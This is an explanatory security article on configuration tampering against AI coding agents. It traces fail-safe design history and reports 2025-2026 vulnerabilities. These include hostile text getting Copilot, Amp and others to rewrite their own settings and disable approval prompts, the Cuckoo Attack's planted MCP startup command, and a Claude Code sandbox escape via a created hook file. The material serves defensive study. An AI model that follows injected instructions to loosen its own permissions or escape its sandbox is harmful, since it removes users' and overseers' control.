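# Configuration tampering against AI agents: unsafe settings at startup and fail-closed design

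## What an AI agent's safety settings are and who can change them

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act on a computer. The user states a task in ordinary language, and the model works through it by calling tools in a loop, such as reading a file, editing it, running the tests and using the results to choose the next step. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI can do this on a developer's own machine, often with the developer's access to files, passwords and networks. Their limits depend largely on configuration. A few lines in a settings file determine whether the agent asks the user before it runs a command, which folders it may write to and which outside services it may reach.

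Configuration tampering means changing those lines, or any other source of the program's settings, against the will of the user or organisation that relies on them. The change turns the protection off or leaves it weaker than its owner believes, so the attacker does not have to defeat it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider's text could lead Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp to edit its own settings file and so approve harmful commands in advance.

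### The program around the model

*YUL* (2026), a paper on supply-chain security for coding agents, defines a coding agent as a language model plus a harness, the program that runs the model in a loop. The model only produces text, so it acts by emitting a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The harness then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user whether to run it.

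*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) formalizes this division in a proposed design called CapScope. The harness, never the model, holds a finite set of capabilities. Each capability pairs a kind of effect, such as reading a file, with a test on the arguments, such as "the path lies inside the project folder". The harness allows a call only if a capability covers it. Commercial agents are less formal but rely on the same division. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules, and that instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries but not what the program allows. The rules therefore still constrain a model that hostile text has manipulated, as long as they remain in place.

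An agent's enforcement settings are the configuration values that turn these checks on or off or set their strength. The most visible one controls approval prompts. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user must approve most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In Auto mode, which Anthropic has made the usual starting mode for interactive sessions, a classifier (a separate model) reviews each proposed action instead. A third mode skips nearly all prompts and checks, and Anthropic recommends running it in an isolated container or virtual machine. A single value selects among the three modes, so changing it can switch a session from requiring the user's approval for most actions to requiring it for almost none.

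Allow, ask and deny lists refine the mode. Claude Code checks a call against the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and stops at the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. A known weakness of these lists is that a rule about a shell command matches the command's text, so it can miss the same program spelled differently. A sandbox addresses this by having the operating system restrict which files and network addresses a command and its child processes can reach, however the command is written. With the sandbox on, Claude Code by default stops asking for approval of most commands that run inside it, so if someone quietly widens the sandbox, no prompt will catch the change. Codex has separate settings for approval policy and sandbox mode, and at the loosest values of both it runs commands without asking for approval or restricting their access.

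Two other kinds of setting, hooks and MCP servers, make the agent program run code automatically. A hook is a command in a settings file that the program runs at a given event, such as before each tool call. The program runs hooks without involving the model, so a hook can reliably block a call. An MCP server is a helper program or remote service that gives an agent tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for this. The agent program starts local MCP servers as processes on the user's machine. Someone who can add a hook or an MCP server can therefore run code, not just relax a rule. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that Codex's hook events have almost the same names as Claude Code's. It also found that both products now layer fixed rules, a model-based check and a final backstop in the user's prompt or the operating system.

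### Where the settings come from

An agent rarely has one settings file. It collects values from several settings scopes, the levels a setting can come from, and a fixed order of precedence settles conflicts. Anthropic and OpenAI's *Config basics* document different orders:

| Rank | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Managed settings | Command line |
| 2 | Command line | Project files, if the user trusts the project |
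| 3 | Project file, personal copy | Profile that the user selects |
| 4 | Project file, shared through the repository | User file |
| 5 | User file | System file |

An organisation's administrators deploy managed settings, which lower scopes are not meant to override. Codex also has managed settings, but they sit outside the ranking of scopes. Administrators use a separate requirements file to forbid certain values, such as an approval policy of "never", wherever they are set.

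In both products, project settings override user settings. This is useful because a team wants everyone who clones its repository to get the same tools and rules. But strangers can write to the repository more easily than to any other scope, so both vendors have made exceptions. Before version 2.1.257, any Claude Code settings file could start a session in the mode that skips prompts, but a project file no longer can. Codex does not let a project file change where model traffic or telemetry goes, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

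Environment variables, the named values that a program inherits from whatever launched it, have no fixed place in the ranking. In Claude Code, whether a variable overrides a settings key depends on the particular variable and key. One variable for choosing the model overrides every settings file, while another applies only if no file has set the key, so an administrator cannot tell from the ranking alone what a stray variable will do.

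### From launch to first prompt

The startup sequence is the order in which an agent reads settings, applies them, starts helper programs, contacts servers and asks the user for consent. Products differ in the details, but a generic sequence has seven steps, and outside input enters at every step.

1. A user or a script launches the program. It inherits environment variables and command-line flags, so whoever controls the shell profile or the build job has a say already.
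2. The program loads managed settings from a system file, a device-management policy or the vendor's server. Input comes from the administrators and from anyone able to act as one.
3. It reads the user's own settings, which any process running under the same account can normally write.
4. It reads the project's settings and checks whether the user has trusted the folder. If not, an interactive session shows a trust prompt, the question an agent asks before working in a folder, whose answer may activate the settings stored there. Everyone who can commit to the repository has input here.
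5. It merges the scopes, then starts hooks, MCP servers and other helpers. Claude Code has a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers. Remote servers begin to supply tool descriptions.
6. The user types a request and the model goes to work. Source files, web pages and tool results now flow in, and their authors may be anyone.
7. The program picks up changes to its settings during the session. Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits at once, including edits to permissions and hooks, so a write during step 6 can take effect minutes later.

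The fifth step is easy to overlook. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) showed that in both Codex and Claude Code, once a user trusts a repository, code that the repository controls can run before the user types anything, through helper programs and the agent's routine inspection of the project. The model is not involved, and the user sees no approval prompt for a shell command.

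### Three channels, four positions

An attacker can reach these steps through configuration files, environment variables, or a control-plane API, which is the interface for managing an agent's configuration and permissions. Which of these channels an attacker can use depends on the access they already have.

| Position | Channels within reach | Scopes that can no longer count as trusted |
|---|---|---|
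| Repository contributor | Project files, and environment values that those files set | Project |
| Author of text the agent reads | Any settings file the agent itself can write | Project, often user |
| Holder of a stolen token | Control-plane API | Managed settings, if the token carries that right |
| Process running as the user | User and project files, environment variables, launch flags | Everything except settings that the user's account cannot write |

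A repository contributor needs a victim to open the folder and, for most settings, accept the trust prompt. This is a small obstacle. Datadog Security Labs points to a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects as part of a job application.

An attacker who controls only a web page, a bug report or a tool's output has no write access to the victim's machine and has to make changes through the agent. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) reports that text from such low-privilege sources can instruct agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline, to modify their own configuration files. The change persists after a restart.

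Administrators can set Claude Code's managed settings in a web console, and machines that sign in with the organisation's account receive them. An attacker with a stolen credential that such a console accepts could change these settings, which take the highest priority, without access to a developer's computer.

Malware running as the user can already do whatever the user can, but the agent's settings also give it a way to come back and to spread. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the Mini Shai-Hulud malware of May 2026, which compromised about 323 packages on npm, the JavaScript package registry. The malware wrote a startup hook into Claude Code's settings so that its credential stealer ran again before ordinary interaction began, and it searched the disk for other repositories where it could add the same hook. Clearing the conversation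 or replacing the model would not have removed these hooks. Malware running as the user can also forge consent, because Claude Code records trust decisions in a file in the user's home folder, which the user's own processes can normally edit.

Configuration tampering differs from prompt injection, in which hostile text gets a model to propose something the user did not ask for. Prompt injection acts on the model, whose proposals are still subject to the program's rules, while tampering changes the rules themselves. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), an analysis of add-on instruction packages for agents, notes that a configuration change affects every later operation of the agent, not only those that involve the package responsible. An attacker can use prompt injection to tamper with the configuration, and the author of a web page usually has to. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating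 Systems* (2026) lists "configuration manipulation" as an attack in its own right, in which someone gets the agent to rewrite its configuration file with the security measures turned off. The repository contributor, the token thief and the malware can all tamper without the model's help, so a model that resisted every injection would close only one of the four routes.

### When is a merge of settings safe?

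Let *B* be the set of actions that the trusted scopes permit, and *A* the set that an attacker-controlled scope permits. The program merges the two into an effective set *E*, the actions that will actually run. The merge is safe if

*E* ⊆ *B*

that is, if the attacker's settings never add an action that the trusted scopes had not already permitted.

Suppose an agent can read a project file, edit it, test the code, and upload files to an outside server. The user permits the first three actions, so *B* = {read, edit, test}. A hostile repository's settings permit *A* = {read, test, upload}. Which actions the agent may take depends on the rule for merging *A* and *B*.

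| Merge rule | Effective set | In the example | Within *B*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override: the attacker's scope ranks higher and replaces the other | *E* = *A* | read, test, upload | No |
| Joined allow lists | *E* = *A* ∪ *B* | read, edit, test, upload | No |
| Restrict-only rule | *E* = *A* ∩ *B* | read, test | Yes |

Override and joining are safe only when *A* already lies within *B*, meaning the attacker has requested no new permissions. The restrict-only rule, which lets a less trusted settings scope tighten a protection but never loosen it, is safe for every possible *A* because the intersection of two sets always lies inside each of them. In the example, however, the agent loses the ability to edit. An attacker who permits nothing at all reduces *E* to the empty set, which makes the agent useless but is not a breach. The rule also prevents an honest team's repository from pre-approving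 its own build command.

Claude Code uses all three rules, for different keys. Ordinary values follow override, so, as Anthropic points out, a repository's file can turn hooks back on after a user has turned them off in the user file, because the repository's file ranks higher. The program joins allow lists, which can widen what is permitted, and also joins deny lists, which can only narrow it. If a project can only supply a list *D* of forbidden actions, it permits everything outside *D*, and intersecting that set with *B* leaves *B* minus *D*, which can never exceed *B*. The program therefore applies a repository's deny and ask rules at once, "since they only restrict", but holds back its allow rules until the user has answered the trust prompt. Accepting that prompt in effect adds the repository's allow list to *B*.

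When two values for a setting differ in strictness, the stricter one applies under the restrict-only rule. Claude Code follows this rule for a few security settings. It also has an option that lets the settings of a program embedding it "tighten policy but not loosen it", in Anthropic's words.

*B* and *A* must include commands that the program runs itself, as well as the model's tool calls. Otherwise the condition misses a hostile hook or MCP server, which the program starts without any tool call. Environment values are harder to include, because they can change which program a permitted command starts without changing the command's text. Datadog Security Labs argues that a list of dangerous variable names will always be incomplete, because any program can give its own meaning to a variable.

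The merge also requires the program to find and read *B*, but a policy file may be missing or garbled, or the server that holds it may not respond. A program fails closed if it refuses or restricts operation when a protection or its configuration is missing, invalid or unreachable. It fails open if it then carries on without the protection. Security engineers have long preferred refusal, a principle they call fail-safe defaults, but agents do both. When Claude Code's auto mode relies on a server to review an action and receives no verdict, the program denies the action. In a headless run, with no person present to answer prompts, the same program skips any user or project settings file it cannot parse and continues with the rest, so any deny rules in the skipped file do not apply during that run.

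When Gemini CLI's folder-trust feature is on, a headless run in an untrusted folder stops with an error, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. A command-line flag or an environment variable can waive the check for the session, so whoever writes the build job decides whether it applies.

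## Before 2025: the older rules for unsafe settings and failure

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) listed eight design principles for computers that several people share. One was fail-safe defaults, which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Under this principle, a system denies access by default and its designers state the conditions that permit it, rather than allowing access by default and listing the exceptions.

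The argument depends on what happens when somebody makes a mistake. Suppose an administrator has to protect a hundred files and forgets one. If the system opens only the files on a list, the forgotten file stays shut, and the first person who needs it complains. A list of files to close would leave the forgotten one open, and nobody would have a reason to report it. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to detect a wrongful refusal quickly, but thought wrongful access could go unnoticed in normal use. An agent's deny list has the same weakness, because a misspelled deny rule blocks nothing and the sessions look the same as before.

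Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, during initialization and recovery as well as normal operation. An agent breaks this rule if it starts a project's helper programs before determining whether the user trusts the project. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed. An agent's stored trust decision is one such result.

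They also wanted protections to be easy enough for people to use routinely and correctly, which frequent refusals make harder. They treated the principles as guides rather than absolute rules, so a violation was a warning to review the design and either account for the trouble or show that it was unimportant.

### When a system should fail open

Safety engineers sometimes want the opposite behaviour. An electromagnetic lock on a fire door needs current to hold the door shut, so it releases when the power fails and people can get out. People who work on AI agents would say the door fails open, but the lock trade calls such a lock "fail-safe" and one that stays shut "fail-secure". Computer security uses "fail-safe" to mean nearly the reverse.

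A rough calculation shows what decides the choice. Suppose a check is unavailable when a request arrives. Let *p* be the probability that the request is hostile, *H* the harm if a hostile request goes through, and *L* the loss if the system refuses an honest one. Allowing the request costs *pH* on average, and refusing it costs (1 − *p*)*L*. Refusal is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*)

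If a hostile command would do 99 times as much harm as a delayed build, refusing does less harm on average once more than 1% of such requests are hostile. In a burning building, a locked door could kill people (*L*), while an open one might let someone steal equipment (*H*), so the threshold is close to 100% and the door should open.

*p* depends on why the check failed. In a random power cut, the people at the door are the usual ones. But if an attacker can cut the power, block the policy server or corrupt the settings file, requests that arrive during a failure are much more likely to be hostile than usual. A designer who estimates *p* from ordinary outages will choose to fail open too often.

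When a system fails closed, anyone who can break the check can stop the work. Saltzer and Schroeder counted unauthorized denial of use as a security violation, alongside the unauthorized release and modification of information. Designers can reduce *L* by keeping some harmless functions available or by letting a trusted person override the refusal.

A system can also fail closed for some actions and open for others. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. The rule depends on direction because letting an intruder in and trapping someone inside cause different losses. A program can likewise keep reading files while refusing to run commands.

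### Weaknesses with catalogue numbers

The types of fault behind configuration tampering had catalogue numbers long before coding agents appeared. The numbers come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of software fault types maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. CVE numbers, by contrast, identify individual vulnerabilities in particular products.

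The entry closest to the attack is MITRE's *CWE-15*, which covers system settings that an outside user can control. It dates from 2006 and was called "Setting Manipulation" until 2008. In one of its examples, a program sets the machine's network identity to a number given on the command line. MITRE warns developers that any list of such cases will be incomplete, and advises them to ask which values an attacker should never control. For an agent, those values must include every enforcement setting.

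The fault had appeared in language-model software by 2024. GCVE's *CWE-15 External Control of System or Configuration Setting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, links 175 vulnerabilities to CWE-15. One of them, described in a May 2024 advisory, affects lollms-webui, a web interface for running language models. In versions up to 9.3, the interface for changing settings had too little protection, so a remote attacker could turn off code validation, which was itself a setting, and then run code of their choice.

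MITRE's *CWE-454* describes a weakness at startup, in which a program sets the initial values of critical internal variables from inputs that untrusted people can modify. In one example, a web application turns on debug mode whenever a visitor's request includes a debug switch, and in that mode the login function makes every visitor an administrator. Observed cases include programs that accepted an alternative configuration directory from an environment variable. MITRE recommends avoiding outside control of such variables, or else restricting it to an allowlist.

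MITRE's *CWE-636* describes failing open, where a design responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. MITRE traces the fault to a wish to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down. Its example is a network switch, which normally sends traffic only to the intended recipient. When its address table overflows, the switch may start broadcasting traffic to every connected machine. An attacker can overflow the table deliberately and then listen to the traffic, which is the case where *p* rises because the attacker caused the failure.

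MITRE's *CWE-455*, a narrower entry under the same heading, covers programs that neither exit nor change their behaviour after a security-relevant error during initialization, such as a badly formatted configuration file. In MITRE's sample code, a failed lookup leaves the user's identity number unset, and the program treats the missing number as zero, which is the administrator's number. Claude Code fits the definition when, in a headless run, it skips an unreadable user or project settings file that contained deny rules. MITRE calls this weakness under-studied and rarely reported, but GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists a later case in agent tooling. In that record, updated in July 2026, Amazon assigned CWE-455 to a flaw in its AWS API MCP server and listed version 1.3.47 as the patch.

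A product can be unsafe as shipped, without any of these faults. MITRE's *CWE-1188* covers insecure defaults that the developers expect an installer or administrator to change. Developers often choose such defaults to make a product easy to use from the start. If no one changes them, an attacker doesn't need to tamper with anything, and an integrity check that compares the settings with the shipped version will pass.

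### Environment variables: the linker and sudo

Unix systems had to deal with hostile environment variables early because of set-user-ID programs. Such a program runs with the rights of its owner, often root, the administrator account, but the ordinary user who starts it supplies its environment variables.

On Linux, the first code to act on that environment is usually the dynamic linker, which loads the shared libraries a program needs before the program's own code runs. One variable tells the linker to load extra libraries ahead of all others, and functions in those libraries can replace the ones the program would otherwise use. This is useful for testing, but without a countermeasure it would also let any user run their own code inside a root process.

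The linker therefore has a secure-execution mode. It applies when the process's real and effective user or group identities differ, when a program gives extra privileges to an ordinary user's process, or when a Linux security module triggers it. In this mode, the linker cancels or restricts the effects of more than twenty variables listed in the Linux manual's *ld.so(8)*, and removes them from the environment before the program can read them. The linker can still preload a library, but only if the file is in a standard system directory and has a special permission mark, which libraries rarely have.

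The restriction also affects people with legitimate reasons to use the variables. A user cannot point a privileged program to a private library folder, and the linker ignores requests for debugging output. An administrator can restore that output by creating a particular file in a system directory, where ordinary users cannot write. Exceptions for an agent should be kept in a similarly protected place.

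One variable in the manual was fully an enforcement setting. In versions 2.4 to 2.22 of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, a user could set it to zero to disable pointer guarding, which makes it harder for attackers to hijack a program through corrupted memory. Since version 2.23, the variable no longer has this effect and pointer guarding is always on. The developers removed the switch instead of restricting who could use it, so users lost an option that few of them needed.

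The program sudo, which runs a single command as another user, needed its own defence because the linker's secure-execution mode is triggered by a difference between the real and effective identities, and both are the new user's by the time the command starts. For years sudo kept the caller's environment and removed the variables its maintainers knew to be dangerous. But interpreters have their own variables, and in 2005 the maintainers had to add some used by the bash shell and the Perl language to the list of those removed.

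Sudo 1.6.9, released in 2007, reversed the default. Sudo now builds a minimal environment and copies in only the variables on a list of those to keep. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended this move from exclusion to permission, and it answers the objection that Datadog Security Labs later raised about lists of dangerous names in agents. As many administrators know, a command that works normally can fail under sudo because sudo has removed the variable that sets a proxy address or a preferred editor. They can add the missing variable to the list, or let a user keep the whole environment and give up most of the protection.

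### Repository configuration: Git's ownership check

Git, the version-control program that most software projects use, looks for a repository in the current folder and then in each folder above it. It applies the configuration of the repository it finds, which can name programs for Git to run. On a shared computer, another user could therefore plant a repository in a common parent folder, such as the top of a Windows drive, and wait for someone to use Git anywhere below it. Some developers' command prompts run Git automatically to display the current branch, so for them just opening a terminal could trigger the attack.

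Git's developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2022-24765, in version 2.35.2 in April 2022 and in updates to several older release lines. Git now checks who owns the repository's folder and refuses to proceed if it isn't the current user. Users can list folders as safe exceptions, but Git ignores exceptions in the repository's own configuration, so a repository cannot mark itself as safe.

The check also broke legitimate jobs, because build servers and containers often create a project folder under one account and run Git under another. Within days the developers added a wildcard that marks every folder as safe, which removes the ownership check from any build job that uses it.

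Git's ownership check was a good test for the attack at hand, but owning a file is weak evidence of having written it. Cloning a repository does not copy the remote side's configuration file, but unpacking an archive that contains a whole repository does, and the unpacked files pass Git's check because they belong to the person who unpacked them. A signature, like those that software-update systems attach to new releases, would give evidence of who issued the files. The lack of such evidence mattered again in 2026, when agents ran Git in hostile folders.

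### Project folders: Workspace Trust

In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor, a project folder can contain settings, build tasks and debugging instructions written by someone other than the user. A setting may name the program that an extension runs, so a developer who opened a stranger's project only to read it could end up running the stranger's code.

Workspace Trust, which Microsoft introduced in version 1.57 of Visual Studio Code in mid-2021, asks whether the user trusts whoever wrote the files in a folder. If not, the editor opens the folder in Restricted Mode. The user can still read and edit files, but until they grant trust, the editor does not run tasks or start debugging, ignores project settings that could lead to code execution, and disables extensions whose developers have not declared them suitable for this mode. Restricted Mode lowers *L* because a refusal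 still leaves the user with a working editor.

In Restricted Mode, however, a developer who wants to build the project loses much of what makes the editor useful, and so has an obvious reason to trust the folder. Users can also trust a parent folder, which covers everything they later put inside it, or turn the feature off. They must decide whether to trust authors they may never have met, which is hard to do well. The folder then stays trusted while its contents change, so a later update can bring in a new build task under the old consent. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem with remembered checks. Restricted Mode also doesn't stop a malicious extension from running code.

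### When the program can write files and act on text

Each of these defences relies on a difference the software can observe. The linker compares two user identities, Git compares the folder's owner with the current user, and Visual Studio Code checks whether the user has trusted the folder. An agent that follows hostile text normally shows none of these differences, because it runs under the user's own account, writes files that belong to the user, and usually works in a folder the user has already trusted.

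Restricted Mode is also based on the assumption that a person can safely read a hostile file as long as the editor does not execute it. Reading is riskier for an agent, because the contents of a file can influence its next tool call. If a plain text document contains an instruction, the agent may act on it, even by editing its own settings.

Saltzer and Schroeder described the general form of the problem. Their simplest example of protection is a hardware register that limits which part of memory a program can use. They wrote that "there would be no protection" if any running program could load the register with a value of its choice, so only a privileged supervisor program may do so. An agent that can edit its own enforcement settings is like a program that can load its own register.

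They also asked whether a user named O'Hara could gain access to a certain file. Answering this requires checking O'Hara's present permissions, then whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. With an agent, this chain can include text that the agent reads. O'Hara may have no account on the machine but can post a comment on a public bug report. If the agent reads the comment, follows it and can write to the file that holds the agent's permissions, O'Hara can change those permissions. File permissions alone will not reveal this route, because only the user's own account writes to the file. Denying the agent write access to that file breaks the chain even when the model follows the comment.

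## From mid-2025: agents that could rewrite their own settings

In the summer of 2025, researchers found several coding agents that could change their own permission settings. These agents could write files in the project folder without approval, and one of those files controlled which actions needed approval.

Developers would soon tire of an agent that asked before every edit, so letting it write freely is reasonable by itself. To see what happens when the settings file is among the files it can write, let *s* be the contents of that file, and let *U*(*s*) be the set of actions that the agent may take without asking under those contents. If *U*(*s*) includes rewriting the file, the agent can replace *s* with any other contents *t*, and then take any action in *U*(*t*). The set of actions within its reach is therefore

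⋃ *U*(*t*), over every possible *t*

If any one setting can turn off all approvals, this union contains everything that the agent's tools can do under the user's account. Until the edit, the user still sees the prompts that *s* requires, so the agent still seems restricted.

### How GitHub Copilot could switch off its own prompts

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that can work as an agent inside Visual Studio Code. In mid-2025 the editor had an experimental setting, present in the ordinary release, that approved all of the agent's tool calls automatically. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how hostile text could get Copilot to turn this setting on. The flaw, CVE-2025-53773, worked in four stages:

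1. The attacker places instructions in a source file, a web page, a GitHub issue or a tool's output, and Copilot reads them while working on the user's request.
2. Copilot adds the automatic-approval setting to the workspace settings file. This edit needs no approval, and Copilot creates the file and its folder if they don't exist.
3. The editor applies the new setting at once, and all confirmations stop.
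4. Copilot follows the attacker's next instruction and runs a terminal command, with no prompt.

Rehberger's demonstration opened a calculator on Windows, macOS and Linux. He also showed that an attacker could use the same method to install remote-control malware. A version with invisible instructions worked several times, but he found it unreliable, and models often refused to follow the instructions.

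Copilot saved its edits to disk before showing the user the "keep" and "undo" buttons, so "keep" did nothing, according to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*. The developers chose this behaviour so that the agent could change several files step by step. It was harmless for most source code, which does nothing until somebody runs it, but the editor reloads its settings after each change. In a test by a GitHub researcher, Copilot altered the command that starts an MCP server, and the new command opened a calculator before the researcher could review the edit.

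Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it and told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue. The test prompts in GitHub's account contain the dates 27 and 28 May, which suggests that GitHub's researcher had found the problem about a month before Rehberger reported it. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzuk also found it independently, and Microsoft's advisory, *MSRC_CVE-2025-53773* (2025), credits all three outside researchers.

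Microsoft published the advisory with its August 12 updates, and Rehberger considered the flaw fixed from then on. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10 and lists only Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14 as affected, with the fix in 17.14.12. Rehberger had demonstrated the attack in Visual Studio Code, a separate product, so its users could not learn from the advisory which version was safe.

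Microsoft also classified the flaw as command injection, in which a program fails to neutralize special characters in a command. That describes the result better than the cause, since the terminal command in the fourth stage could be well formed. The agent could change the setting that decided whether the command needed approval. This design fault is closer to MITRE's older category for outside control of system settings.

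### The same fault in Amp, Roo Code, Cursor and Kiro

Copilot's flaw was one of several. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes another, which Rehberger found in Sourcegraph's agent in early July 2025. BeyondMachines, a security news site, lists CVE-2025-53536 among the flaws of Roo Code, an agent that runs as a Visual Studio Code extension. On 7 July, another researcher reported CVE-2025-54135 to the makers of Cursor, a code editor built around an agent. The details became public on 1 August, with a severity score of 8.6.

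| Agent | File it could write | What the file controlled | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amp | Its own configuration | Which shell commands ran without approval, and which MCP servers started | Sourcegraph patched Amp soon after the report |
| Roo Code | The editor's workspace settings | Which programs the editor started by itself | Version 3.22.6 |
| Cursor | The project's MCP configuration | Which helper programs started | Version 1.3.9 closed a gap that let the agent create the file without approval |

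In Amp, as in Copilot, the attacker could change an enforcement setting directly. In Roo Code and Cursor, the approval rules stayed unchanged and the agent still needed permission to run a command in the terminal, but it could write the command into a file that another part of the software would later execute. The same method worked in Amp, through its MCP servers. A vendor who protects only the approval setting therefore leaves a way around it. The Roo Code attack also required the user to have turned on automatic approval for file writes. Many users do so for convenience, without expecting it to allow commands too.

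Kiro, a coding editor from Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a similar flaw. According to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, AWS fixed it in version 0.1.42 by 5 August 2025 and issued no CVE number, which makes the flaw harder for organisations to track. Rehberger had recommended keeping the list of approved commands in the user's profile rather than in the workspace. This prevents repository contributors from changing the list, but a team can then no longer share it through the repository. It also works only if the agent cannot write to the user's profile, and in GitHub's test of Copilot, the agent changed the user's own settings file, outside the project.

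The fault recurred in Kiro. In July 2026, the security company Intezer (2026) reported that an attacker could use a malicious MCP configuration to bypass Kiro's approval step and run arbitrary code.

### The Cuckoo Attack: a hostile line in an edit the user requested

Requiring approval before every settings edit would have interrupted the attack on Copilot, but it gives less protection when the user has asked for the edit. *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu et al., September 2025) presents an attack designed around such requests. The paper assumes a fairly careful user who watches the agent and would refuse an obviously destructive command. The attacker cannot access the user's machine and can only publish material online, such as a code repository or a blog post.

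The researchers copied the repository of a popular MCP server and altered the copy's installation instructions. A user gives the agent the copy's address and asks it to install the server. Installation normally involves editing a configuration file that contains the server's startup command, so the edit looks right. But the altered instructions lead the agent to put the attacker's command in front of the real one.

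The attacker has to keep the real command, because the agent program reports an error if an MCP server doesn't reply when started. With both commands in place, the server works normally and the user has no reason to reopen the file. The attacker's command runs every time the server starts, so it downloads the malware again if antivirus software deletes it. In the full demonstration, on an isolated network, the infected laptop connected back to the researchers' control machine and gave them command-line access.

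When the installation instructions included a download from a suspicious-looking address, the agent often left that command out without comment, but it kept the command when the address resembled the server's name. The model was judging whether the command looked plausible in context, so an attacker who writes the context can make a malicious command look plausible.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed developers on whether they hand such tasks to agents. The questionnaire mixed six configuration tasks with seven unrelated ones to hide its purpose. About 80% of respondents had let an agent set up a development environment from a project's instructions or were highly willing to. The figures were 74% for build files and 73% for editor settings. The main text reports 124 participants and the appendix 112, without explaining the difference. Participants came from professional networks and online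 forums and mostly reported willingness, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often developers do this, but they are enough to show that a request to edit configuration would not seem unusual.

The survey also suggests that warnings have limited effect. Of 64 participants who used automatic approval, 49 understood its risks, and 44 of those 49 said they would or might keep using it.

The researchers tested nine pairings of agent and editor, counting Copilot twice because it runs in two editors. The agent could plant the command with its editing tool in six pairings and through the terminal in all nine, so restricting the editing tool alone was not enough. The planted command ran in eight pairings, all except Cursor. The researchers thought Cursor might filter out joined commands in this particular file, but they expected other configuration files to remain usable against it.

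The attack needed one to five approvals when automatic approval was off, most of them for ordinary installation steps. When it was on, seven of the eight pairings that offered the feature needed none. The paper reports one outcome per pairing and no success rate over repeated attempts, so it shows that the attack is possible in these products but not how reliable it is. Microsoft and ByteDance, which makes the Trae editor, confirmed the vulnerability.

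### Asking before the agent edits sensitive files

Vendors responded by protecting the paths where settings are stored. Visual Studio Code 1.104, released on 11 September 2025, added a confirmation step before the agent edits certain files (*August 2025 (version 1.104)*, 2025). By default, this step covers common system folders, files outside the workspace, and dotfiles, whose names begin with a dot and which often hold configuration. Users can change the list of protected patterns. The file that contains this list also needs protection, because otherwise the agent could empty the list and then edit the other files without confirmation.

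The same release changed the automatic approval setting that Rehberger had abused. The developers had noticed that people turned it on without much thought to the consequences, and that some wrongly believed they needed it for another feature. They gave the setting a clearer name, added a warning at first use, and did not carry over old values, so everyone who had turned it on, intentionally or not, had to do so again. This would also have disabled the setting wherever an attacker had planted it under the old name.

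For path protection to work, the program has to know which file a write will really reach. Let *P* be the set of protected locations and *n* the path named in a request to write. The operating system may redirect the write, so let *r*(*n*) be the location where the data ends up. The program must ask for approval, or refuse, whenever

*r*(*n*) ∈ *P*

A program that tests only whether *n* is in *P* can miss a redirected write. *P* must also include locations where no file exists yet and the settings of any other agent on the machine. Flaws in 2026 resulted from products omitting one of these.

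### Settings files that do not exist yet

Most projects start without a settings file, and the program then uses its defaults. A missing file is also convenient for an attacker, who can write the whole file without having to preserve anything. Copilot created the workspace settings file if it was absent. Before version 1.3.9, Cursor asked the user before editing a sensitive dotfile but not before creating one.

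Claude Code's sandbox had the same gap, described in GitHub's *GHSA-ff64-7w26-62rf* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's advisory for CVE-2026-25725. On Linux, Claude Code used a tool called bubblewrap to restrict where commands could write. The sandbox made the project's settings folder writable and the personal settings file inside it read-only, but it protected the shared settings file only if that file existed when the session started.

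If the settings file didn't exist, malicious code inside the sandbox could create it and add a hook. When the user next restarted Claude Code, the program read the new file and ran the hook outside the sandbox, with the user's full privileges. The sandbox had restricted the malicious code as intended during the session, but the program later trusted a file that the code had written. The US government's vulnerability database (NIST, 2026) lists the flaw as a trust boundary violation, the classification that GitHub assigned.

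The flaw affected every version of Claude Code before 2.1.2, and the advisory of 6 February 2026 rated its severity 7.7 out of 10. Anthropic credited a researcher who reported it through the HackerOne bug-bounty service. Automatic updates delivered the fix, but users who update manually had to install it themselves.

A read-only rule that attaches to an existing file cannot protect a file that is missing. A designer can create an empty placeholder before the sandbox starts and make it read-only, or make the whole folder read-only. The second option also covers settings files that a future version of the program might introduce, but it blocks legitimate work that writes to the folder.

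### SymJack: an approved copy that lands somewhere else

A symbolic link is a file-system entry that points to another path. When a program writes to the link, it normally changes the file at that path. Developers use links to share files between folders. Git stores links in repositories, so cloning a project can create links that a stranger chose.

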